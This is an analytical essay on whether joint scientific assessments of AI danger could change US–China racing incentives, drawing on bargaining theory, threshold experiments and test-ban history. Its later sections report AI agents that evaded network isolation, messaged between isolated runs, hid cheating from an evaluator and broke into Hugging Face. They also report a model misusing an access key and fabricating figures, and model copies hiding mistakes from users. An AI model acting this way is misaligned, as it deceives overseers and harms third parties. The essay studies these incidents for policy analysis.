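American and Chinese officials have started talks on AI without publicly citing either report, and people disagree about whether a better report would make a difference. Optimists think rivals race partly because neither knows how dangerous the race is, so both would have a reason to slow down if they learned it was very dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues, who reviewed proposals for AI treaties, cite the related argument that without international collaboration, competition could lead states to neglect safety. Sceptics think governments race because they want power and distrust each other, and that no report would change either motive.

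### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in the case of war. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) examines why states fight even though both sides know beforehand that war is costly, which means there should be some settlement they both prefer. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, one has an 80% chance of winning, and fighting would cost each of them 10. The stronger state expects 70 from a war and the weaker one 10. Any peaceful division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90 leaves both better off than war would.

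Fearon argues that most familiar explanations of war do not show why states fail to find such a division. No world government exists to stop them from fighting, for example, but that does not stop them from bargaining. He thinks two explanations hold up if leaders are rational.

One cause of war is private information, which one side has and may have reason to hide from the other. A government knows its own strength and how much it is willing to sacrifice. It can often get a better deal by exaggerating both, so its rival cannot simply take its word, and the two may go to war over a disagreement that honest talk would have settled.

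In a commitment problem, both sides would gain from a deal but neither can trust the other to keep it. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its neighbour well, but nothing will force it to keep that promise once it is strong. The neighbour may therefore prefer to attack while it still can.

Fearon also considers disputes over things that states cannot divide, but finds this explanation less convincing because governments can usually compensate each other in some other way. Powell (2006) argues that these disputes are really commitment problems. This matters for AI because many people describe the race as one that only one country can win. Even then, the rivals could agree that the winner will share the benefits, but the loser would have no way to enforce the agreement.

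The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's account to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. It claims that both problems, especially commitment problems, add to a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. If so, the sceptics have a strong case, because a panel of scientists cannot make a government keep its word.

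### What an assessment can reduce

Neither Washington nor Beijing knows how dangerous a future AI system will be. Fearon has good reason to leave this kind of shared uncertainty out of his two explanations for war, because two equally ignorant governments can still make the same guess and bargain on that basis.

But his puzzle assumes that both sides know war is damaging. In an AI race, they may not know how damaging the race could be. If both badly underestimate the damage, each will think the race is worth running and see nothing to bargain about. A scientific assessment can correct that mistake, provided the research exists. Of the three problems, shared uncertainty is the only one an assessment can reduce directly.

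An assessment based on published work can reveal little private information, such as how far ahead a rival's laboratories are or how much the rival would give up to win. Evidence about danger is a partial exception. Suppose American officials learn from their own companies that a new kind of system is hard to control. They would want China to hold back, but they would want that even if the danger were small, because a rival that holds back is easier to beat. Chinese officials therefore have reason to doubt an American warning, and American officials would doubt a Chinese one for the same reason. Both might believe the warning if it came from a panel that gains nothing from either side's delay, provided the companies let the panel see the evidence.

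An assessment may reduce a commitment problem indirectly by changing how much a government expects to gain by cheating, though it cannot make that government more trustworthy.

### An invented race between two states

A simple example shows when this happens. Two states each decide whether to race for advanced AI or hold back. The numbers below are invented and measure how much each state values each outcome.

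- A state that wins the race alone gets 100, and the loser gets 0.
- If both hold back, each gets 40.
- If anyone races, there is a probability p that people lose control of the AI, which costs each state 200.

If both states race, each has an even chance of winning and expects 50 − 250p. A state that races alone expects 100 − 300p. A state that holds back while the other races expects −200p, because it bears the risk of disaster with no chance of the prize.

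| Chance of losing control (p) | Both hold back | Both race | Race alone | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 45 | 94 | −4 |
| 10% | 40 | 25 | 70 | −20 |
| 25% | 40 | −12.5 | 25 | −50 |

When p is below 4%, both states prefer racing to joint restraint, so there is no deal for them to make. Scientists who accurately reported such a low figure would give both governments a reason to continue racing.

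Between 4% and 20%, both states prefer joint restraint to a race, but each would do even better by racing in secret while the other held back. This is a commitment problem, and the states need verification to solve it. At 10%, a state expects 40 from joint restraint and 70 from undetected cheating, but only 25 if inspectors catch it early enough for the other state to join the race. Inspectors would then have to catch about two-thirds of cheating to make it unattractive.

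The level of danger also determines how much cheating inspectors must catch. At 5% they would have to catch about 95% of it, and at 15% only about 35%. If a report persuaded both states that the danger was 15%, not the 5% they had assumed, they would still need verification, but a much less intrusive system would be enough. Governments that would refuse to open every laboratory might accept inspectors at a few large data centres.

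When the danger is above 20%, a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, because racing alone is then worth less than 40. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, since holding back would not reduce the danger and would give up the chance of winning. Each state therefore holds back only if it is confident enough that the other will. At 25% it must think there is at least a 71% chance of that, and at 40% a one-in-three chance is enough.

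Climate policy can have the same structure. According to *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, if warming beyond some threshold meant catastrophe, a large emitter such as China or the United States would have reason to cut its emissions as long as it was confident that enough others would cut theirs.

The example supports the hopeful view if a report moves both governments' estimates of the danger past the 4% or 20% threshold. It supports the sceptical view if their estimates stay between the same thresholds, or if the governments care about something that scientists do not measure. Each state might, for instance, see losing the race as a disaster and rate it at −100 instead of 0. At a 25% danger, it would then need to be 83% sure, instead of 71%, that its rival would hold back before doing so itself.

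Scientists may also find that AI is more valuable than governments had thought. If winning were worth 200 and nothing else changed, the states would prefer joint restraint only if the danger exceeded 20%, and each would gain by cheating until the danger reached 40%. The two AI bodies report on growing capabilities as well as risks, so the same document could make a government both more worried and more eager to win.

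The example assumes that the danger is the same whether one state races or both do, an assumption that deserves its own research. Competition might raise the danger, because each side would cut corners to keep up. If the chance of disaster were 10% with one state racing and more than 28% with two, a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. A finding on this question could therefore change a government's decision even if the two states didn't trust each other.

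### When a report gives a range

No panel could honestly publish a single figure for p. It might report that the probability lies between 2% and 30%, without saying which values are more likely. A government that wants to race can then plan on 2% while its rival plans on 30%, and both can cite the report accurately. The Safety Report's four scenarios for 2030 leave readers a similar choice.

A wide range of estimates can still settle the question if every value in it leads to the same conclusion. If the experts said that p was between 6% and 18%, the two governments could still disagree threefold about the danger, but both would conclude that restraint is better than a race and needs verification. If the range were 25% to 60%, both would conclude that neither would gain by cheating. A range from 2% to 30% would not settle the question, because it includes values from all three parts of the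 example.

Weights would help even if the range stayed wide. In this example a government needs only its average estimate of p, because every expected value is linear in p. If the experts reported an average estimate of 10%, a government that preferred 2% would have to explain why it disagreed with them, which it doesn't have to do when they give only a range.

### When the two sides believe different things

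Suppose one government believes that p is 2% and the other believes it is 30%. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second expects a payoff of −60 if it holds back alone and −25 if it joins in, so it races too, although it thinks the race is a terrible mistake.

The two governments could still strike a bargain in principle. The confident government expects 45 from the race and 40 from joint restraint, so a payment slightly above 5 would win it over. The worried government would gain 65 by avoiding the race, so it could easily afford this. But the confident government thinks it would get 94 by racing alone, so it would be tempted to take the payment and race anyway. A small payment could therefore settle the disagreement about the science, but the commitment problem would be harder to solve.

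If one government puts the risk at 10% and the other at 25%, both want joint restraint, but only the first is tempted to cheat. The more worried government would then insist on inspecting its rival and might see little need for inspectors at home. The rival would be unlikely to accept that, especially if it did not know the other's estimate. A shared assessment could help even without full agreement, because each side could explain its position by reference to the same text.

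### Laboratory games about uncertain thresholds

Economists have tested part of this reasoning with games about climate change. Barrett (2012) theorizes in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* that countries can easily coordinate to avoid a catastrophe if they know the exact threshold that would trigger it and if avoiding it is worth much more than it costs. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be makes no difference, but uncertainty about the threshold usually makes coordination collapse.

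Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the theory on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, who played in groups of ten and did not know that the game was about the climate. Each player had €11 to spend on poker chips for the group. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. Each chip bought earned every player in the group 5 cents, but if the group bought too few, each player lost €15. Players also had €20 each that they could not spend, so that nobody would lose money overall. Before buying, players each proposed a group target and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

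When the players knew that the group needed 150 chips to avoid the loss, eight of the ten groups bought enough. In each of the other two, one player bought far fewer chips than promised. When the players knew the threshold but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups bought enough.

When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought 77 on average, about half as many as groups that knew the threshold. Nine of the ten groups bought so few that they were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth still had a 93% chance of it. When the loss was uncertain too, groups bought 80 on average. A computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold at the end of each game, and all 20 groups with an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

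Players can have a reason to buy expensive chips when they know how many chips the group needs, but not when they know only a wide range. If the group needs 150 chips and the other nine players have bought 15 each, a player who skips the five expensive ones saves €5 and loses €15. If the number needed could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth 15 cents to the buyer, plus the 5 cents that every chip earns each player, but an expensive chip costs €1. The ten players together gain €2 from it, so the group would benefit if someone bought the chip, but no player has a reason to.

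By the same arithmetic, cooperation should fail when the range is wider than about 16 chips, because a single chip then no longer repays its buyer. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

| Where the threshold could be (chips) | Groups out of 10 that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least as many chips as they pledged |
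|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 condition, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. In the 140 to 160 condition, where the range was only ten chips wider, every group lost. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of the 2012 paper so closely that the researchers probably reused the same groups, so the follow-up does not independently confirm those two results.

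In both studies, the players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2011) also tested groups without that knowledge. Each player in a group of six had €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the group fell short of the threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money. All ten groups reached a known threshold of €120. When the threshold could be anything from €0 to €240 and the players knew the odds, two of ten groups collected €120.

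The researchers tried two versions with unknown odds. In one of them, a student alone in another room decided how likely each threshold would be, without knowing what the task was for, and the researchers did not know the result. One group in ten collected €120 in one version, and none did in the other. The difference between two successful groups and one is too small to prove much, but average contributions were also lower when the players did not know the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), the published version, concludes that uncertainty is particularly harmful when the odds are unknown. Unknown odds are the nearest laboratory equivalent to a report that gives a range without probabilities.

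The groups with unknown odds mostly knew what they should do. They proposed targets close to €120, much like the groups that knew the threshold, but then contributed too little to reach them. Members were also very sensitive to one another's first moves. In the version with the student in the other room, the weakest group contributed €6 in the first round and €26 in total, while the strongest contributed €14 and €118. Visible early effort seems to matter more when the science is vague.

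An assessment would normally arrive after a race has started. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested a similar situation in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using almost the same ten-round game with 240 people in Western Australia. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly learned that scientists had narrowed the threshold range.

Without a warning, the average chance of avoiding the loss was 42%. A warning that narrowed the range to $84 to $156 did not help, leaving the chance at 38%. A warning that narrowed it to $108 to $132 raised the chance to 61%, compared with 90% for groups that had known the threshold from the start. The improvement was not statistically significant, with only ten groups in each condition. Even after the precise warning, most groups aimed for about $120, the middle of the range, which left them with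 a large risk that about $2 more from each player would have removed.

### How far the games apply to AI

The most useful lesson for AI is that a government's incentive to cheat depends on how much its own cheating adds to the danger. If everybody knew that one more training run would cause a disaster, no government would want to start it. But if the run adds only a little to a vague danger, the government that starts it gets the whole benefit and bears a small part of the risk. In the invented race, this second case corresponds to a low p, where a government does better by cheating.

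AI researchers are a long way from identifying a threshold. In the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed, the amount of computing above which a model should face international rules ranges from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Part of the difference arises because some proposers want to regulate far more models than others do. The proposers also treat computing power as a rough first filter for risk and do not claim that disaster begins at a particular number. Still, cooperation collapsed in the laboratory with a much narrower range, from 140 to 160.

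Encouragingly, uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm. Governments may not need to agree whether losing control of AI would be a serious accident or the end of humanity, as long as they agree that the loss would far outweigh what they would gain by racing. Panels could therefore spend less effort describing the worst case and more working out what would cause it.

The games probably make cooperation look easier than it would be for rival states. No player gained from another's loss, whereas winning an AI race is valuable partly because the other side does not win. Players also could not hide their contributions, which everyone saw afterwards. They accepted the researchers' description of the threshold, while governments may doubt what a panel tells them.

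In other ways the games may be too pessimistic. Barrett and Dannenberg's players decided only once and could not punish anyone who broke a pledge. Ten strangers are also harder to coordinate than two governments whose officials meet regularly. Uncertainty did less damage in Hurlstone and colleagues' repeated game than in the single-round version. The games also tell us little about how a president weighs national security, because the players were students playing for a few euros.

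Barrett and Dannenberg, who ran the experiments, do not expect better science to be enough. They recommend enforcement that does not depend on knowing the threshold, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Under those restrictions, a country would lose more than it gained by staying out, so joining became worthwhile as long as others joined too.

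### Why it matters that both sides accept a finding in public

In the invented race, suppose both governments have privately concluded that p is 25%. Each would hold back if it expected the other to do the same, but each thinks the other believes p is 10%. Cheating is the better choice at 10%, so each expects the other to cheat and decides to race. Both end up with −12.5 instead of 40, although they agree about the danger.

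It may not be enough for each state to learn what the other believes. Suppose Washington discovers that Beijing also accepts the 25% figure, but thinks Beijing does not know that Washington accepts it. Washington will then expect Beijing to race for fear that the United States will, and so will race itself. Restraint is secure when both states know the finding, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end. Game theorists call this common knowledge.

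Governments can create common knowledge by publishing a finding together, but not by collecting the same intelligence separately. If American and Chinese officials publicly accepted the same sentence about loss of control at the same event, each side would know that the other had read it and knew that its rival had too. A confidential exchange could do the same for the two negotiating teams, but not for ministries, companies and allied governments that had not taken part.

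The experiments fit this argument, though they did not test it separately. All the players in a group received the same instructions and knew that the others had too. In the questionnaire after the 2012 game, players who knew the threshold were more trusting, and Barrett and Dannenberg attribute this to each player recognising that the others had a strong incentive to be trustworthy. On this explanation, players needed to see the others' reasons to cooperate as well as their own.

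A signature shows that a government has read a finding, but it is weak evidence that the government believes it, for the reason Fearon gives about private information. A government that secretly believed p was 2% would gain by signing a statement that it was 25%. If the statement persuaded its rival to hold back, the government could race alone and expect 94. Its rival would learn more from sacrifices that a government would avoid if it believed p was low, such as delaying a model or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

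Even so, a government that has signed and so publicly accepted a finding will find it harder to tell its parliament, companies and allies that the danger is imaginary, and other states can quote its words back to it.

Neither AI body currently produces findings of this kind, because no government has to accept its conclusions. Both reports are public, so each government can assume the other has access to them, but it cannot tell whether the other agrees. To change either side's calculation, both would have to accept publicly that a country racing in secret would be likely to harm itself, which is more specific than the "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi endorsed in Shenzhen.

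## Can a panel know enough, and report in time?

Even a finding that the United States and China both publicly accepted would be of little use if it were wrong or out of date. Neither AI body has a right to inspect models, so its experts depend on what developers, government institutes and academics publish. The experts also need months to write a report, and developers release new models in the meantime.

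### What developers keep from view

A developer's most capable model is often unreleased. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the main cause was a highly capable research model that OpenAI kept for internal use. The UN Panel had published its preliminary report less than two weeks earlier. Experts who work from published research would have had little or nothing to read about that model, as would a rival government trying to judge how far ahead OpenAI was.

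Developers and governments have better reasons for hiding security work. If testers discover that a model can break into widely used software, publishing the details would help attackers, so they will normally want the software repaired first. But an outsider who sees no published result cannot tell whether the testers found nothing or something alarming, and a nervous rival may assume the worst.

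Military use of AI is the hardest for a panel to assess. The UN Panel is not allowed to cover it, and armed forces rarely publish how well their systems perform. If a defence ministry adapted a commercial model to choose targets, the Safety Report could cite only what the ministry chose to announce.

Voluntary disclosure fills some of these gaps, but unevenly. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI published six more cases of unexpected behaviour by its models in mid-September 2026 and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been ad hoc and too infrequent. It said decisions about AI should rest on "evidence that people outside the companies building frontier models can examine for themselves". It will prioritise cases that reveal a new mechanism or challenge an assumption about safety.

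That is a sensible way to choose cases for other engineers to learn from, but nobody can calculate from them how often models misbehave. It also makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. If Chinese developers disclosed less than American ones, an assessment based on disclosures would make American agents look more dangerous, even if they weren't.

### The American request to withhold models from Britain

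Britain's AI Security Institute, where most of the Safety Report's Secretariat works, sees more than the public does because developers voluntarily let it test many of their strongest models before release. In September 2026 the American government showed how easily it could interfere with this access.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their newest models from the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report relayed in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose account Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Earlier in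 the year, the American government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

The institute lost only part of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not provided Claude Mythos 5.1, but that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that Anthropic declined twice within a month to submit a model.

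On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request, so American developers could again share models with the institute early. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) describes this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so the only evidence of the reversal appears to be one newspaper's reporting.

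The dispute lasted a few weeks, but it matters for the Safety Report because some of the best independent evidence about American models comes from the institute. Washington can reduce that evidence with a request to two companies. Washington gave a plausible reason, and nothing suggests it wanted to suppress an unwelcome result. But an official in Beijing cannot check its motives, and would have some reason to treat the institute's published tests as the ones Washington was willing to allow.

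### How quickly the numbers went out of date

The next table sets figures from the two panels' 2026 reports beside the closest later results.

| Finding | Published | Later result | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour | Safety Report, February 2026 | At least 16 hours (May 2026) | The later figure is for success half the time |
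| Best score on the FrontierMath problems: 88% | UN Panel, July 2026 | 97.6% (September 2026) | The later figure is for the hardest problems only, after corrections |
| Employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI: down roughly 15% relative to other workers | UN Panel, July 2026 | 19% (August 2026) | The comparison groups may differ |

The half-hour figure appears to come from METR, an American research organisation. METR times skilled people on software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and estimates the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. The February figure matches the 80% measure, so comparing it with 16 hours exaggerates the progress.

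A fairer comparison uses the 50% measure for both models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models of late 2025. In May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave 16 hours or more for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at least three times as long.

METR cannot say how much longer, because it considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, presumably since too few of them take people that long. Mythos Preview has reached that limit, so a government cannot use the measure to tell whether a rival's next model is twice as good or ten times as good.

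METR's results also change when METR changes its method. In October 2025 the Safety Report's first Key Update put the longest tasks that AI could finish half the time at over two hours, which was probably the figure for GPT-5. In January GPT-5, which had not changed, managed 214 minutes, or over three and a half hours, on METR's revised tasks. In March METR made a correction that cut the results of recent models by up to 20%. A reader who compared the October and January figures without checking the method would have mistaken the revision for rapid progress.

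The growth rate was also out of date. In February, Bengio and colleagues put the doubling time for the 80% measure at about seven months. By July, the UN Panel gave a range of four to seven months for the doubling of task complexity, according to Le Poidevin's Reuters coverage. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months for the 80% measure. Starting from half an hour, the measure would reach a little over an hour and a half in a year if it doubled every seven months, and four hours if it doubled every four. A ministry that planned on the February rate could therefore be wrong by more than a factor of two within a year.

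The mathematics test itself changed. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs FrontierMath, found errors in 42% of the problems and published a corrected version of the hardest tier in June 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra solved all but one of that tier's 43 problems and later solved the last one, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The UN Panel's series begins in January 2025, before the hardest tier existed, so the 88% must cover easier problems too. There seems to be no later figure that is exactly comparable, but a model that solves nearly all of the hardest problems can probably solve the rest.

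The employment estimate went out of date more slowly. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) puts employment among the youngest workers in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers, up from 15%. Part of this modest change may come from the choice of comparison group. The UN Panel's conclusion that the effect differs between countries does not depend on which American figure is right.

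Findings about how models behave have also lasted better than test scores. In February, Bengio and colleagues warned that models had become more likely to exploit loopholes in evaluations. Within months, OpenAI's agents did so on a scale the writers could not have described. Officials would do better to rely on such findings than on a test score, which may be out of date by the time they quote it.

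Governments may also react to an AI forecast in ways that change the outcome, for instance by restricting training runs that the forecasters assumed would go ahead.

### The brief of 21 September 2026

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a first thematic brief while OpenAI's incident was still in the news. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the panel's web page for the brief, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got round restrictions on their network access between May and July 2026. They passed messages between runs that OpenAI meant to isolate from one another, tried to conceal that they had cheated an evaluator, and broke into some of the two companies' systems, without a person directing each step. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, from dpa-AFX, reports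 that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published their main reports on 26 August. The brief came out 26 days later, about ten weeks after the breach and on the eve of the General Assembly's annual debate.

The members used disclosures by both companies, METR's investigation and wider research on AI agents, and added no observations of their own. These sources are better evidence than a panel can usually expect. Hugging Face, as the victim, had no reason to protect OpenAI, and METR's investigators could examine OpenAI's internal records. But OpenAI supplied much of the raw material, including the records that METR examined, so the accounts are not fully independent.

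In their main argument, the members distinguish mistakes from what researchers call misalignment, where a system acts toward a goal that conflicts with what its users or developers want. Developers can often reduce mistakes by making a system more competent, but if the system is misaligned, this may make matters worse because it becomes better at pursuing the wrong goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the brief as describing the incident as a documented example of misalignment, in which the agents together pursued a goal that developers had not assigned. The members also found that network isolation, monitoring and response had failed at the same time.

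More importantly for rival states, the members also conclude that a failure in one company's AI can spread to other companies and countries, and that anyone who sees only their own incidents will miss some patterns. If so, the United States and China would each learn something from the other's accidents. The members support this claim with reasoning more than data, since nobody has pooled the two countries' incidents.

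### Where observation ended and projection began

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI distinguish what happened in 2026 from what more capable agents might do later. Their press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. The members do not estimate how likely a severe case is or when it might happen, but they do not treat that uncertainty as evidence that systems will remain controllable. They write that some experts find human extinction and similar outcomes plausible, others think them highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists.

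This is careful, but it doesn't give governments the number they most need. A state that put the danger of a race at 2% and one that put it at 25% could both read the brief and keep their estimates.

The press release was bolder, saying that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a broad claim to draw mainly from one company's incident, even with other research behind it. Bengio said that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". That is only partly right. The damage to Hugging Face was real, but the agents were taking part in OpenAI's internal tests, and some of their tasks were effectively impossible to complete as intended, according to The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*. Agents doing ordinary office work might behave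 differently.

News outlets repeated the boldest lines. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of AI, although the Panel's members made no recommendations. They had reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage risk and offered these methods as options. The Panel was partly responsible for the confusion, because one member's statement in the press release, "We need to adapt existing safeguards", sounded like a recommendation.

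Guterres supported the brief the same day and encouraged experts from AI companies and safety institutes to engage with it. Also that day, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control. Governments must have negotiated most of the declaration before they saw the brief, so the declaration is poor evidence of the brief's influence.

### Misaligned agents or bad engineering

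Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton but has "zero concerns" about the recent incidents. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, quotes him as saying the agents did exactly what their developers had asked and the isolated test environments were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents "totally preventable". He was talking about the incidents in general and did not address the brief.

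Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks with China, called the breach the "responsibility of OpenAI management". An official who regards it as a management failure will probably want better management, and may see little need for an agreement on loss of control.

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) criticise the brief, asking why the members chose this case first and why they treated it as a problem peculiar to agents. In their account, OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly, so harmful shortcuts were predictable. They think that talk of misalignment shifts blame from the company to the model, and that legal liability would already justify action without relying on contested claims about catastrophe. They also object to the Panel's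 lack of transparency.

Tucker and colleagues have a good point about the brief's language. The members state that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand and do not imply a humanlike mind. Yet elsewhere in the brief they write that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward for the benefit of the group. Tucker and colleagues argue that the text an agent produces shows only what is plausible given its training data and input, so readers should not infer motives from it. If they are right, however, supervisors who read that text to catch misbehaviour will miss some of it.

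The members' case for liability is less complete. They noted difficulties with causation, with defining reasonable care, and with losses too large for one firm to cover. Liability is also mainly a matter for national courts. An American judge can order OpenAI to compensate Hugging Face, but the threat of such an order does little to reassure China's government about American agents or the US government about Chinese ones.

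The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. In the press release, the members call neglected cybersecurity the "default interpretation and immediate lesson". Unlike LeCun, they think a danger would remain once developers had fixed the test environments, because current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions.

OpenAI's September disclosures help a little with this question. IT-Online reports that a model answering a routine question about earnings in a California county used an exposed access key without authorisation, still could not get the figures, and made some up. In another case, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, many copies of the model added instructions to their own working notes to hide mistakes from the user. Better isolation of the tests would not have prevented the model from inventing figures or hiding mistakes,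 so these cases support the members. They do not show how common the behaviour is. OpenAI counted 27 affected summaries in a further case, but that count does not give a rate without the total number it checked.

Some critics also suspect the companies' motives. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, accuses AI laboratories of asking for regulation to escape liability for what they build. Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposes a slowdown, but a slowdown would leave his company with unsold chips. A scientific panel could be useful because its members have less at stake. However, Bengio had warned publicly about loss of control long before he became co-chair, so a reader who already disagreed with him could discount the brief.

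### Shortening the delay

Short updates between editions, such as the Safety Report's Key Updates, work best for numbers. They would work better if the writers printed the test version, success rate and date beside each figure. The writers should also say when a test has reached its limit, since "at least 16 hours" means something different from "16 hours". Updates do not give the writers access to evidence that developers have withheld.

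Thematic briefs can respond to events more quickly, but their text is less settled. The members released the September brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same link, with earlier versions listed below. Readers can therefore see what changes, which is better than silent correction, but a diplomat who quotes a sentence in a negotiation may find that it has changed by the next meeting. The members could settle on a final version after a month or two of outside comment, and use that period to answer Tucker and colleagues.

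Getting evidence earlier would save more time than writing faster. The brief came out ten weeks after the breach. The main technical reports took more than six of those weeks to appear, and the members then needed less than four to produce the brief. Even if they had written it overnight, governments would have waited until late August.

Rules on reporting could shorten that part of the delay. On 9 October Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times, which could give American officials quicker warning. The panels would benefit only if the government or the developer also published the reports, and a government that had just learned how a model broke into a company might want to keep the details secret for some time. OpenAI says it will work with other developers, researchers and regulators on more objective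 criteria for disclosure. These criteria could help the panels if companies in both countries adopted them.

Access for outside evaluators would help most with unreleased models. METR's investigation shows what they can contribute, since its staff could examine records that no member of the UN Panel had seen. But a government can interrupt such access, as the British case shows, and evaluators must usually keep some of what they learn confidential. A panel given secret results could write a better-informed report, but readers would have to trust conclusions they could not check. Evaluators could reasonably compromise by publishing whether a model had exceeded a stated danger level and how they tested it, without details that would help an attacker.

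A rival government would still have to trust the evaluators. Chinese officials are unlikely to accept a verdict on an American model from an American or British institute alone, and the Panel's members cannot vouch for tests they did not see.

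## What joint technical findings between rivals achieved before

The United States and the Soviet Union had a similar problem in the 1950s, when neither would take the other's word that it had stopped testing nuclear weapons. Their governments sent scientists to Geneva to work out together what instruments could detect. Experts from both blocs met there regularly for twenty years from 1976. In the late 1980s a much wider group of countries set up expert panels on the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. If shared findings can change what rivals do, these three efforts should provide some evidence of it.

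### The Conference of Experts, 1958

Fallout from nuclear tests in the atmosphere alarmed people in many countries. In 1954 an American test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat, and one man died. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), a history of the early talks on a comprehensive test ban treaty, explains that both superpowers were willing to discuss a ban, but the United States wanted a control system before any agreement because it feared that a closed society could test in secret. The Soviet Union wanted the ban first because it thought inspectors would spy.

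In April 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that scientists meet before diplomats negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, objected that a ban was a political matter, but agreed a month later. The Soviets regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, while the Americans wanted to find out whether a treaty was workable.

Each government chose its own delegates. According to the historian Kai-Henrik Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the three Americans reflected the split in Washington: one opposed a ban, one moderately favoured it, and the chairman, the physicist James Fisk, counted as neutral. Britain, France and Canada also sent scientists. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a senior diplomat. Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent delegations too, but according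 to Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account for the CIA, they only presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared.

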